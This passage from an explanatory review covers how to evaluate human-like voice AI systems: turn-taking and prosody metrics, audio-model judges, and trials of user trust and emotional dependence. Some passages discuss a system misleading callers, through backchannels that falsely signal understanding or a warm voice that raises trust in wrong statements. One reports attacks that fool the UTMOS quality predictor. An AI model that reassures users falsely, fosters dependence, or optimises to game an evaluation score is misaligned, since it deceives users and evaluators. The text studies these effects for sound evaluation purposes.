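| Repair call, original | 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.6, 1.7, 2.0, 2.2 | 1.65 | 2.10 | −1.88 |
| Repair call, late reply | 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.7, 2.0, 2.2, 4.0 | 1.95 | 3.10 | −2.53 |
| Argument, original | 1.9, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3, 2.5, 2.6, 2.8, 3.2 | 2.45 | 3.00 | −2.73 |
| Argument, late reply | 1.9, 2.1, 2.2, 2.5, 2.6, 2.8, 3.2, 4.7 | 2.75 | 3.95 | −3.35 |

The late reply in the repair call changes the mean of all eight exchanges by only 0.30 but the mean of the worst two by 1.00. Including the worst quarter therefore makes the measure more sensitive to a single awkward silence when the other exchanges are ordinary.

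### What the test of TurnNat found

Zhang and colleagues took clips of 20 to 25 seconds from human conversations and altered the timing in one of five ways. They delayed a reply by 1.2 to 2 seconds, moved a reply earlier so it cut into the other person's turn, removed a reply, inserted a turn where the speaker should have continued, or added two or three extra backchannels. They made 200 pairs of each kind, 1,000 in total.

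Three listeners compared the original and altered clips in each of 150 pairs and chose the one with more natural turn-taking. They preferred the original in 70% of judgments. The preference was strongest for late replies (76%) and weakest for inserted turns (66%). Listeners also heard some editing flaws, especially where a reply had been moved forward. But the alterations lowered the naturalness ratings by more than they raised the ratings for editing flaws, so bad splices probably don't explain most of the preference.

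The best version of TurnNat scored the original higher in 88% of the 1,000 pairs, compared with 81% for an existing VAP model without further training. In the pairs that tested missing replies, TurnNat scored the original higher 84.5% of the time, so a system that never speaks would not automatically do well, as it does on pause handling.

The 88% measures how often TurnNat detected which clip the researchers had altered, so it does not mean that TurnNat judges naturalness better than people do. Listeners disagreed with the researchers' answer 30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues used the listeners only to confirm that the alterations were audible and did not report how closely TurnNat's scores follow individual listeners' ratings.

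### Ranking systems with such a score

TurnNat did much worse when Zhang and colleagues also compared original clips with altered clips from other conversations. The original scored higher in only 67.6% of these comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. For late replies, the figure fell from 95% when originals were compared only with their own altered versions to 62% when other conversations were included.

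The invented scores show how this can happen. Each original scores higher than its altered version, so accuracy within pairs is 100%. But the unaltered argument scores −2.73, below the repair call with the late reply, at −2.53, because people who are arguing are harder to predict even when the conversation is natural. TurnNat therefore gets three of the four possible comparisons between an original and an altered conversation right, or 75%.

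If an evaluator scores one system on bookings and another on complaints, the difference in scores might come from the callers. Both systems should be tested on the same tasks with similar callers. The shop's staff should be tested the same way, because a score of −2.5 is hard to interpret without a human score to compare it with.

Averaging helps a great deal when the calls are comparable. Under the bell-curve assumption behind *d′*, 67.6% corresponds to a *d′* of about 0.65. With 25 independent conversations for each system, the better one would have the higher average about 99% of the time. That assumes faults as large as the ones Zhang and colleagues created, and two good systems may differ by much less. Averaging also cannot remove the bias from giving one system harder calls.

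TurnNat measures only the timing of speech, so a quick reply with the wrong pickup date can score as well as one with the right date. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and they have not validated the score on real conversations between people and AI systems.

A highly predictable system could also outscore people. Suppose that at some point in a call people reply early 50% of the time, a little later 30% and late 20%, and that the predictor has learned these probabilities exactly. People's average surprise is then 1.03, while that of a system that always replies early is 0.69. Comparing the system's spread of gaps with the staff's would reveal its regularity, as it did for the system that always answered after 300 milliseconds.

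## Measuring voice, emotion and manner automatically

If a system answered "Thursday? You told me today!" after exactly the right gap but in a delighted voice, it would pass every timing measure. Other programs score the voice, emotion and manner of a reply, and they are cheap enough to run that the bicycle shop could score every call it takes instead of the few dozen a panel has time for. But real people do worse than machines on several of these scores, so a high score does not necessarily mean a system is human-like.

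### What the programs compute

Many papers report a predicted mean opinion score. Engineers train a neural network on clips that listeners have rated, so that it can estimate the rating of a new clip from the sound alone. *Attacking UTMOS* (Huang and Toda, 2026) describes one of the most common predictors, UTMOS, which was trained on the output of 187 speech synthesizers and voice converters. Its ranking of systems correlated with listeners' at above 0.9. Cooper and Yamagishi used the same collection to show that a system's score depends on what else is in the test. A UTMOS score therefore estimates how listeners would have rated a clip heard alongside those 187 systems, all from 2022 or earlier.

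Word error rate measures how clear the speech is. A speech recogniser transcribes the reply, and a program counts the wrong, missing and added words and divides the total by the number of words in the correct text. If the system says "You can pick it up on Thursday" and the recogniser misses "it", the word error rate is one in seven, or 14%.

For pitch, a program estimates how fast the speaker's vocal cords are vibrating, many times a second, and calculates how much the values vary. Hallur, Thebaud and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Prosody and Rhythm Evaluation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, also give simple formulas for pace. If someone speaks *W* words in *T* seconds, of which *P* seconds are pauses of at least 0.2 seconds, then:

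- Speech rate = 60*W* / *T*
- Articulation rate = 60*W* / (*T* − *P*)
- Pause ratio = *P* / *T*

A mechanic who says 45 words in 15 seconds, with 3 seconds of pauses, has a speech rate of 180 words a minute, an articulation rate of 225 and a pause ratio of 0.20. The medians in about 3,000 hours of English conversation were 176, 238 and 0.26.

A dialect classifier estimates how strongly a clip resembles each of several accents. In *Style Amnesia* (2025), the classifier Voxlect agreed well with human annotators, scoring 0.81 out of 1, and did better than the general model Gemini 2.5 Pro.

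Emotion classifiers usually estimate arousal (how worked up the speaker sounds), valence (how pleasant) and dominance (how much in control). Programs measure emotional match by correlating these values between questions and answers. The correlation is high if excited questions tend to get excited answers.

Interpersonal stance is the speaker's attitude towards the other person, such as warm or cold, polite or rude. Researchers can measure it by asking an audio language model, a general AI model that accepts sound as well as text, to choose one description from each pair.

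### Seven systems and the people they replaced

In *SPEARBench*, Thebaud, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied most of these measures to seven speech-to-speech systems and to people. They used Seamless Interaction, a large collection of face-to-face English conversations, some improvised from assigned roles and some closer to everyday talk. From 2,007 conversations, they extracted 5,419 dialogues in which one person asks a question and the other answers, with at least one earlier turn for context. Each system heard the context and the question, which together averaged about 15 seconds of speech, and then answered. The programs scored both the systems' answers and the original human ones.

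| | Predicted quality (1 to 5) | Reply delay | Answers that overlap the question | Turn-taking score | Arousal match | Pitch variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 2.22 | 742 ms | 33.8% | 4.99 | 0.53 | 0.321 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.72 | 2,137 ms | 0% | 5.31 | 0.19 | 0.161 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 4.11 | 1,154 ms | 0% | 5.35 | 0.25 | 0.299 |
| GPT-audio-1.5 | 4.36 | 959 ms | n/a | 4.74 | 0.11 | 0.118 |
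| GPT-Realtime-2 | 4.27 | 2,182 ms | 23.6% | 5.33 | 0.06 | 0.164 |
| Mini-Omni | 3.92 | 1,243 ms | 58.1% | 3.10 | −0.02 | 0.128 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 4.19 | 1,176 ms | 0% | 5.23 | −0.02 | 0.176 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 4.34 | 2,724 ms | 0% | 5.34 | 0.07 | 0.219 |

Every system replied more slowly than people and varied its pitch less, though Gemini 3.1 Flash Live came close on pitch. The systems also matched the questioner's arousal much less closely than people did. They did better on valence, where the best system's correlation was 0.29, compared with 0.36 for people. These results suggest that a system is more likely to detect that a caller is unhappy than to respond to how upset the caller is.

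Thebaud and colleagues acknowledge that the pitch result depends partly on which voice each system used. Girard and colleagues tested eight voices from each of six speech synthesizers and found that voices within a system differed about three-quarters as much as the systems differed from each other. They also found that more pitch variation made listeners more likely to want to talk to a voice, but not more likely to pick it as the more human of two voices. Flat pitch may therefore make a system less appealing without revealing that it is a machine.

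The people had an advantage on arousal because they sat face to face and knew the whole conversation, while the systems heard only a few turns. Some of the people's match may also come from the situation, since two actors told to quarrel will both sound worked up even if neither adapts to the other. *Breaking the Pair* (Nilabh and Sharma, 2026) addresses a similar problem by switching speakers, to separate what is specific to a pair from each speaker's own habits. For SPEARBench, one could replace each answer with one from a different pair of actors playing the same roles. Any match that remained would be due to the situation.

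SPEARBench also scores each answer for emotional naturalness, taking into account the context and the speakers' relationship. The scoring program comes from work on *TRACE*, a set of 8,434 pairs of recordings labelled as natural or unnatural. Human answers averaged 11.10, while the systems' averages ranged from 9.21 to 10.91. GPT-audio-1.5 and Qwen3-Omni tied for the best system score even though they barely matched the questioner's arousal, so emotional naturalness and arousal matching are not interchangeable measures.

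The stance measure hardly distinguished the systems from people or from each other. People's answers had the same stance as the question 97.1% of the time, and the systems' answers did 95.7% to 98.0% of the time. A perfect match wouldn't always be desirable either, since a shop should not reply rudely to a rude caller.

The seven systems do not include GPT-Live. The results cover only single answers, so they don't show how a system's tone changes over a long call. Thebaud and colleagues have not yet compared the benchmark's results with listeners' judgments.

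### Where people score worse than machines

Real people get by far the lowest predicted quality scores, partly because of how they are recorded. People talking face to face breathe, mumble and move about, and their microphones pick up the room. Synthetic speech has none of these problems unless someone adds them. Huang and Toda note that predictors like UTMOS often do poorly on speech unlike their training data, including noisy speech and the output of newer, better synthesizers.

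Recording conditions are probably not the whole explanation. Girard and colleagues passed the actors' recordings and the synthetic speech through the same simulated telephone line at the same loudness. Three predictors (UTMOS, its successor UTMOSv2 and NISQA) still rated the actors below every synthesizer, although listeners chose the actor as the more human speaker 81% of the time. The simulated line could not remove noise already in the actors' recordings. But even among synthetic clips alone, which had no such noise, the clip with the higher UTMOS or UTMOSv2 score was less likely to sound human to listeners. NISQA's scores showed no relationship with human-likeness, and none of the three reliably predicted whom listeners would rather talk to.

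The predictors' training is a likely cause. UTMOS was trained on ratings of synthetic speech, in which good and bad clips would have differed mainly in buzzing, glitches and other synthesis faults. A network can predict such ratings well by detecting clean, steady speech, but improvised speech is often neither clean nor steady.

Human speech had the highest word error rate in SPEARBench, at 27.1%, compared with 5.8% to 26.7% for the systems. Spontaneous speech contains half-words and restarts, which cause speech recognition errors. A low error rate is useful when a shop's callers need to understand a pickup date, but it does not make a system more human-like.

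SPEARBench counts any overlap with the question as an interruption and treats fewer interruptions as better. People overlapped the questioner in 33.8% of cases, close to the figure of about 40% that Heldner and Edlund found for changes of speaker in general. Four systems never overlapped the question and so got perfect scores, although no group of people avoids overlap entirely.

Leaving out these overlaps also makes people look slower, because the 742 ms average covers only the answers that began after the question ended. The overlaps lasted 521 ms on average, so counting them as negative gaps would lower people's average to about 315 ms (0.662 × 742 − 0.338 × 521).

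Five of the seven systems also beat people on turn-taking naturalness. This score comes from TurnNat, which favours predictable timing, and people are probably less predictable than a system that always waits for silence. The result is all the more striking because TurnNat's predictors learned from human conversations in the same collection. (TurnNat's original scores are never positive, while these are, and the SPEARBench paper does not explain the conversion.)

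The dialect results are harder to interpret because the paper's text and table are inconsistent. Thebaud and colleagues write that there is little to no correlation between the dialects of questions and answers, and that no system follows the questioner's dialect. But their table lists a matching coefficient of 0.53 for people and 0.28 to 0.54 for the systems, so Gemini 3.1 Flash Live appears to match dialect as well as people do. One possible explanation is that most speakers in the collection, human or machine, sound mainly North American. Depending on how the researchers calculated the coefficient, that shared accent could make it positive even if no speaker adapted to another. Evaluators should not rely on the dialect figures until the researchers resolve the inconsistency.

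### Comparing a speaker with similar people

An average across all speakers can also be a poor standard, because what is normal depends on the speaker and the situation. In the conversations that Hallur and colleagues analysed, the median pitch was 122 hertz for men and 201 hertz for women. People who sounded more worked up varied their pitch more (a correlation of 0.54), spoke a little faster and paused less.

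Hallur and colleagues therefore compare a recording with those of similar people in a similar state. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Measure the average pitch, pitch variation, speaking rate and pauses in the recording.
2. Choose a matching group of people from the 4,000 hours of Seamless Interaction. For average pitch, the group is people of the same sex. For pitch variation and pace, it is people with similar arousal or dominance.
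3. Find where each measurement falls within the group. A value at the 50th percentile is exactly typical.
4. Flag anything below the 5th percentile or above the 95th, and report each measurement separately instead of combining them into one score.

By design, this should flag about 10% of real people. Hallur and colleagues checked this on speakers whose recordings had not helped to set the limits, using both a matched group and a pooled group of everyone:

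| Speech tested | Flagged against everyone | Flagged against similar people |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch variation, calm speakers | 21.1% | 10.2% |
| Pitch variation, worked-up speakers | 16.1% | 9.5% |
| Pitch variation, least dominant speakers | 18.3% | 8.9% |
| Speaking rate, worked-up speakers | 15.8% | 12.5% |
| Share of time spent pausing, worked-up speakers | 13.2% | 10.8% |

The pooled comparison wrongly flagged about a fifth of calm people as abnormal, mostly because calm people vary their pitch less. Matching removed nearly all of these errors. For average pitch, the pooled comparison flagged a plausible 9.9% of men, but almost all for low voices, so it would have passed a synthetic male voice with an oddly high pitch. It flagged women only for high voices.

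However, this method can miss replies whose arousal doesn't suit the conversation, because the program estimates arousal from the recording under test. If the shop's system answers a furious caller in a flat voice, the program will class the reply as calm, compare it with calm human speech and detect no problem. The shop could catch this by comparing the system's replies to angry callers with staff replies to angry callers.

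Pace is also hard to measure in short replies. Hallur and colleagues measure it only in stretches of speech longer than 12.1 seconds, because shorter ones give unstable results. The human answers in SPEARBench averaged 8.8 seconds, so an evaluator would often have to combine several replies.

The published tests cover only human speakers in one collection of English conversations. They show that the method is fair to people, but not that it detects unnatural machines. Nobody has established how far from typical a voice must be before listeners notice. Hallur and colleagues therefore call the method a plausibility check that complements human judgment.

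### Audio language models as judges of style

Evaluators can also have an audio language model judge directly how a reply sounds. How closely its judgments match people's depends heavily on what kind of agreement researchers measure.

Automatic judges agree most closely with people when ranking whole systems. For *SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026), people and an automatic judge compared 416 pairs of replies. Their system rankings correlated at 0.90 in Chinese and 1.00 in English. Errors on individual replies tend to average out in such a ranking.

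Agreement on individual replies is more mixed. *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles* (2025) compared people's and two models' ratings of how well systems followed style instructions, such as speaking slowly. Gemini's ratings correlated with a person's at 0.64, slightly higher than the 0.60 between two people, while GPT-4o's correlated at only 0.36. For style in role-play, both models agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other, but agreement between people was only 0.25, so matching it is not much of an achievement.

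*Dimension-First Evaluation of Speech-to-Speech Models with Structured Acoustic Cues* (Chandra, Miller and colleagues, 2026) evaluates delivery separately from content and voice quality. For each aspect, people compared two replies and said whether the first was better, the second was better, both were good or both were bad. The table shows how often each judge gave the same answer as people about delivery, on two sets of recordings.

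| Judge of delivery | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the audio | 21% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with only a transcript | 30% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a transcript and written measurements | 40% | 48% |
| Another round of human labels | 82% | 75% |

Giving Gemini audio of the replies barely improved its results. Chandra and colleagues got better results by using other programs to measure pitch, pace, emotion and predicted quality, then giving Gemini the measurements as text. Gemini still did far worse than people.

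*ParaPairAudioBench* (Jeon, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models judge style, speaking rate, emphasis, age and gender, using 5,175 pairs of clips. The models scored an average of 32 percentage points below people and did especially badly when the right answer was a tie. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, 2026) kept the words the same and changed only the emotion, the prosody or the timing of an emotional shift, so models could not judge from the words alone. Models that could match recordings to suitable replies in a control task were often less reliable when they had to judge which reply was better.

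*StanceBench* (Wang, Thebaud and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on nine stances, using improvised conversations from Seamless Interaction in which the speakers had been told how to behave, for example "warm" or "aloof". The table's first column of figures is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen "warm" speaker as warmer than a randomly chosen "aloof" one, or the equivalent for another stance. Guessing would give 0.50. Both columns show the range across the five models.

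| Stance | Recovers the assigned role | Correlation with listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.87 to 0.96 | 0.56 to 0.97 |
| Politeness | 0.85 to 0.94 | 0.52 to 0.90 |
| Warmth | 0.66 to 0.81 | 0.53 to 0.80 |
| Attentiveness | 0.76 to 0.92 | 0.00 to 0.40 |
| Honesty | 0.50 to 0.72 | 0.08 to 0.88 |

The correlations are imprecise because listeners rated only 122 samples across all nine stances. But a model can identify what an actor was told to do without matching listeners' ratings of how the actor sounds. For attentiveness, OpenAI's GPT-audio, which SPEARBench uses to judge stance, scored 0.92 for identifying the instruction and 0.36 for agreement with listeners. The clearest stance difference in SPEARBench was that Mini-Omni sounded less focused than people, and this is the kind of judgment on which GPT-audio's agreement with listeners was lowest.

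Much of what these models score as politeness or empathy is in the words. When Wang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Omni transcripts instead of audio, its score for recovering the assigned role fell only from 0.91 to 0.87 for politeness and from 0.85 to 0.82 for empathy. Sound mattered much more for warmth, where the model's correlation with listeners' judgments fell from 0.81 to 0.24. A model that relies mostly on words would probably score an apology well even if the shop's system delivered it in a cheerful voice.

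### Checking a score before using it

An evaluator can test any automatic score in three steps before relying on it:

1. **Run it on people.** The shop should record its staff taking the same kinds of call over the same line. If the score puts the staff below the systems, a higher score does not mean more human-like.
2. **Run it on deliberately damaged speech.** Take good replies and spoil one thing at a time, for instance by flattening the pitch or re-recording an apology in a cheerful tone. Listeners should confirm that they can hear the damage, as they did for the altered timing in the test of TurnNat. The score should fall when the damage affects what it is supposed to measure.
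3. **Compare it with listeners' ratings.** The samples should come from the shop's own kind of calls and include several voices from each system. The score should agree with listeners about replies from the same system, not just about which system is best.

The steps catch different faults. Suppose the shop wants a score for expressive delivery and tries three, with these invented results:

| | Score A | Score B | Score C |
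|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 2.4 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| System | 4.1 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| System with flattened pitch | 3.5 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Correlation with listeners' ratings of the system's replies | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

Score A fails the first step. Score B passes it but does not change when pitch is flattened, so it may be separating staff from the system by something irrelevant, such as background noise in the shop. Only Score C passes all three steps. A correlation of 0.5 would be respectable if two listeners' ratings correlated at 0.6, but poor if they correlated at 0.9.

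The evaluator should also check that the score stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. *When Fine-Tuning Fails and when it Generalises* (2026) found that UTMOSv2 gave the same file noticeably different scores over ten runs, and that two other predictors overrated short clips. Some audio language models change their answer when the two options are swapped, so Wang and colleagues asked every question in both orders. In *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?*, three predictors gave lower scores to English with a foreign accent, as listeners did. A shop using such a score could wrongly mark down a mechanic, or a synthetic voice, for having an accent.

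Passing these checks once does not make a score safe to use as a training target. Huang and Toda had a program repeatedly adjust clean recordings to make them as different as possible from the originals while keeping the UTMOS score up. The results were badly degraded but still scored highly. They also tried the reverse, lowering the score while preserving the quality, and had 14 people rate the results:

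| Recording | UTMOS | Listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.30 | 4.46 |
| Random noise added | 2.51 | 2.01 |
| Adjusted to lower the score | 1.36 | 3.11 |

Listeners clearly preferred the adjusted recordings to the noisy ones, but UTMOS ranked the noisy ones higher. Recordings this misleading are unlikely to arise by accident. But a developer who trains a voice to score highly on UTMOS is also searching for whatever raises the score, so that voice should then be tested with listeners or a different metric.

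## Testing what a human-like voice does to users

A system can do well on every measure described so far and still leave users with false beliefs. Suppose the bicycle shop's system says, in a tired and sympathetic voice, "I looked at your brakes myself, and I'm so sorry about the wait." One caller might think a mechanic is speaking. Another might know it is an AI system but believe it is sorry. A third might accept the pickup date without checking it against a text message from the shop, and a fourth might start phoning in the evenings for company.

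A change in design can cause one of these effects without the others, so each needs its own measure.

| Effect on the user | How to measure it | A weakness of the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Believing the speaker is a person | Ask after the call, before revealing the truth | The question itself makes people suspicious |
| Crediting a known machine with feelings or understanding | Agreement with statements such as "It cared about my problem" | Some people mean this only as a figure of speech |
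| Trusting its statements too much | How often users act on wrong statements as well as right ones | The evaluator has to plant errors, then correct them before they do harm |
| Coming to depend on it | Questionnaires repeated over weeks, along with hours of use | Loneliness can cause heavy use as well as result from it |

The judged-human rate covers only the first effect. The third is easy to confuse with ordinary trust. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK's AI Security Institute, with 2,302 participants, in which people discussed personal matters such as health with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Of those who talked to GPT-4o, 75% later reported following its advice, though it did not improve their well-being. That level of trust isn't necessarily too high, since some of the advice may have been sound.

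To detect excessive trust, the shop could have two voices each give some callers the right pickup date and others a wrong one that contradicts the text message on their phone. With invented results:

| | Accept the right date | Accept the wrong date | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain voice | 90% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Warm voice | 95% | 70% | 1.1 |

Here *d′* measures how well callers distinguish right dates from wrong ones. Callers trust the warm voice more, but most of the extra trust is in wrong dates. A question such as "How trustworthy was the system?" would have shown the increase in trust, but not that it was misplaced.

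### Experiments on voice, wording and backchannels

Older experiments on voice used robots and computer tutors, and *The Human Takes It All* (Kühne, Fischer and Zhou, 2020) reviews several of them. Sims and others found that people judged robots with more human voices to be more capable. Craig and Schroeder found that a virtual tutor seemed more credible and received better ratings for learning with a human or human-like voice than with a classic robotic one. But a human voice doesn't raise trust in every situation. In an investment game run by Torre and others, people trusted a generous robot more if it had a synthetic voice, and a mean robot more if it had a human one.

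*Humanizing Machines* (2025) cites three studies, including *Believing anthropomorphism* by Cohn and others (2024), as evidence that wording such as "I" and emotional language makes a language model seem more credible and less risky. It also cites evidence that these cues backfire when the system fails, because users who expected more get angrier. If the shop tested "I'm so sorry" only on calls that went well, it would see the phrase's benefit without learning how much angrier it makes callers when the system fails.

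A later study, *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), analysed more than 2,000 interactions between people and language models. Warmth and cognitive empathy (grasping what someone else thinks or feels) predicted how human-like the model seemed, how much people trusted it and how close they felt to it. Competence predicted trust and closeness but not human-likeness. This fits Doyle and colleagues' finding that ratings of human-likeness and competence were only weakly related. Because competence also predicted trust, people could trust a capable model too much even if its warmth were removed.

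Users' beliefs about a chatbot also affect how they experience it. In an experiment described in Scientific American, three groups used the same mental health chatbot for 10 to 30 minutes. The researchers told one group that it had no motives, another that it had empathy, and the third that it was manipulative. Most people in each group had the experience they had been led to expect. Researchers testing voices should therefore describe every voice to participants in the same words, because otherwise they may measure the effect of the description instead of the voice.

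Experiments on turn-taking have mostly measured enjoyment. For *Toward Enabling Natural Conversation with Older Adults* (2025), Liu and colleagues studied how older adults interrupt in ordinary conversation, then built a voice agent that supported interruptions and backchannels such as "mhmm". They had the same people try this agent and a version without the interruption feature. Participants found conversations with the full version more natural, engaging and fluent. The comparison can't show how much the backchannels contributed on their own, but *RESPOND* (2026) cites a study of another agent, TalkTive, in which backchannels made older adults more engaged during sensitive health screening.

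Turn-taking can also change how people see the machine and how they talk to it. *Everything Counts* (2025) compares three ways an agent can respond to an interruption: ignoring it, yielding at once or acknowledging it. The agent's response affected the personality users perceived, how long they spoke and how readily they interrupted.

Measuring engagement and fluency doesn't show whether backchannels mislead users. A person who says "mhmm" usually means that they have followed, and OpenAI describes GPT-Live's "mhmm" and "got it" the same way, "so you know it's following along". If the shop's system says "mhmm" while the caller spells "Okafor" and then looks up the wrong name, it has falsely reassured the caller. The shop could test for this by running the same system with and without backchannels and asking callers, before it replies, how sure they are that it has understood. Backchannels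 are misleading if they raise callers' confidence as much when the system has the name wrong as when it has the name right.

### A month of talking to ChatGPT

Dependence takes longer to develop than a laboratory session lasts. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial that 981 people completed. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, to Advanced Voice Mode with a neutral and professional manner, or to the same voice mode with a more engaging manner. They also assigned personal topics, practical topics or no set topic, making nine groups of about 109 people.

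Questionnaires measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, contact with other people from 0 to 5, and both emotional dependence and problematic use of the chatbot from 1 to 5.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) summarises the first analysis, from March 2025, which seemed to favour voice. After adjustment for time spent, people in both voice groups showed less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than those using text. The advantage did not hold for heavy users, and people who used the neutral voice for longer had less contact with others and more problematic use than those using text. Participants who were highly dependent at the start did better with the engaging voice than with text.

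In a revised analysis from October 2025, which replaces the earlier one, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of voice or text. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whatever their assigned condition.

One reason to distrust the first result is that the analysis adjusted for time spent with the chatbot. The researchers assigned the voice at random, but participants chose how long to use the chatbot, and the voice may have influenced that choice. Suppose neither text nor voice affects loneliness. Each condition has 50 lonely people, who score 3 for loneliness and use the chatbot heavily in either condition, and 50 less lonely people, who score 2. With text, the less lonely people are all light users, but with a voice they enjoy, half of them become heavy users.

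| | Text: people | Text: average loneliness | Voice: people | Voice: average loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light users | 50 | 2.0 | 25 | 2.0 |
| Heavy users | 50 | 3.0 | 75 | 2.7 |
| Everyone | 100 | 2.5 | 100 | 2.5 |

Among heavy users, voice seems to reduce loneliness, but only because it led people who were not lonely to begin with to become heavy users. A comparison of all users correctly shows no difference. Something similar could have happened in the real trial, where the engaging voice with no set topic was the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users.

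With about 327 people per mode, the trial would usually have detected a difference of roughly 0.2 standard deviations, so its null result makes a large average effect of voice over four weeks unlikely. It could still have missed an effect on a small number of vulnerable people. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished, and those who left may have reacted differently from those who stayed. Participants assigned to voice could also type, which would have made the groups more alike.

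The link with heavy use is harder to interpret. Phang and colleagues report that the heaviest users had significantly less contact with other people by the end of the study, and more dependence and problematic use. ChatGPT could have replaced time with friends, or people whose social lives were already shrinking could have turned to ChatGPT. Randomly assigning people to different amounts of use would help separate these explanations.

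Participants as a whole finished the month less lonely and less sociable, but every group used the chatbot, so the changes could have happened without it. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a later trial, using typed conversation, that included groups without a chatbot. Students chatted with a supportive AI "friend" called Sam, texted another student they did not know, or wrote a one-sentence daily journal. Texting the stranger eased loneliness, while chatting with Sam did not change it.

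### Voice on the ordinary ChatGPT service

Phang and colleagues also looked at ordinary ChatGPT use. They used a language model to search transcripts for 25 kinds of emotional cue, such as a user seeking support or attributing human qualities to the chatbot. In a preliminary set of almost 400,000 conversations from late 2024, most cues were 3 to 10 times as common in voice as in text.

The difference on the ordinary service probably has a lot to do with who chooses to talk aloud and what they want to talk about. Two other findings count against the idea that a human voice brings out emotion. Standard voice, the slower and less human-like system, had slightly more cues than Advanced Voice Mode. In the randomised trial, the chatbot's own messages contained such cues more often in text than in either voice mode.

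Emotional use was also concentrated among a small number of users. Phang and colleagues followed about 6,000 heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode. For most emotional cues, the program flagged most of these users rarely or never, but it flagged a small number in more than half of their conversations. In a survey of 4,076 users, only a minority of either heavy or ordinary users considered ChatGPT a friend, but those who did showed more emotional cues in their conversations.

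Averages and small panels are poor ways to look for dependence because they can miss a problem that affects few users. If one user in 50 is at risk, a panel of 20 has a 67% chance of including no at-risk users.

### OpenAI's tests of emotional reliance

Before launching GPT-Live, OpenAI tested how it responds when users show signs of relying on it emotionally, giving better responses higher scores. One set of prompts came from real recordings that users had agreed to share. OpenAI wrote the other set from its safety policies and turned the text into synthetic speech.

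| Emotional reliance score | Advanced Voice Mode | GPT-Live-1 | Advanced Voice Mode mini | GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic prompts | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Real users' prompts | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

GPT-Live-1 scored much higher than its predecessor on the synthetic prompts but slightly lower on the real ones. Emotional reliance was the only one of six categories in which its score on real prompts fell. OpenAI notes that the drop was not statistically significant, but this does not show that the two models are equally safe.

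OpenAI does not report the number of prompts in the system card. If each score is the share of acceptable replies and each model answered 200 prompts, the 95% interval for the change would run from a fall of about 13 points to a rise of 1. OpenAI built the real set around cases that Advanced Voice Mode had not handled ideally, which should have favoured the new model, so the lower score is worth retesting with more prompts.

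OpenAI says the synthetic prompts test clear, deliberately constructed risks. Real conversations are more ambiguous, have longer histories and include users who keep pushing the model toward an unsafe answer. OpenAI describes the failures in these conversations as subtler and less severe but still important. The real conversations are better for judging dependence, because people rarely describe it in the terms a safety policy uses.

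Both tests grade a single response, so they can miss harm that builds up over many conversations even when no single reply is bad. Suppose a user tells the system every evening, "You're the only one I can talk to." A kind reply that also suggests calling a friend would pass each time. After thirty evenings, the user may still have called nobody, and the nightly conversation may be part of the reason.

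Grading the content of a reply can also miss much of what is new in a full-duplex system. A murmured "mhmm" or a tender tone could encourage attachment without changing the answer's content. Testing for this would require evaluators to listen to conversations held over several days, and consenting users to answer questionnaires over months. OpenAI has announced that it will measure and monitor emotional reliance in real use over the longer term, which could supply some of this evidence. According to eWeek's *GPT-Live Explained*, OpenAI insists that GPT-Live is meant to be an assistant, not a companion, but only such monitoring can show how people use it.

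### Benefits of talking to a machine

Speech is convenient, especially for people who can't use a keyboard, and some people find comfort in talking to an AI. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on chatbots, describes short-term improvements in symptoms of depression or anxiety with some therapeutic chatbots. It also lists experiments in which AI companions reduced loneliness, partly because users felt heard. The studies vary a lot in results and quality.

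The largest field result comes from job interviews. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm that randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test. In relative terms, AI interviews led to 12% more job offers than human interviews, 18% more people starting work and 17% more staying at least 30 days, although professional recruiters had predicted that AI interviews would do worse. Applicants rated the interviews and the recruiters about equally well in both cases.

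eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* adds that nearly four in five applicants who had a choice picked the AI, possibly for convenience. Technical problems disrupted about 7% of its interviews, and recruiters took about twice as long to review the notes from them. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cautions that the experiment covers one provider, one labour market and one type of job.

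Applicants also rated the AI interviewer as significantly less natural than a person, so its success did not depend on seeming as natural as one. The experiment supports conducting interviews by voice AI, but it provides little evidence about how human the voice should be, because it compared an AI with human interviewers rather than a human-like AI voice with a plainly mechanical one.

### Whether near-human voices sound eerie

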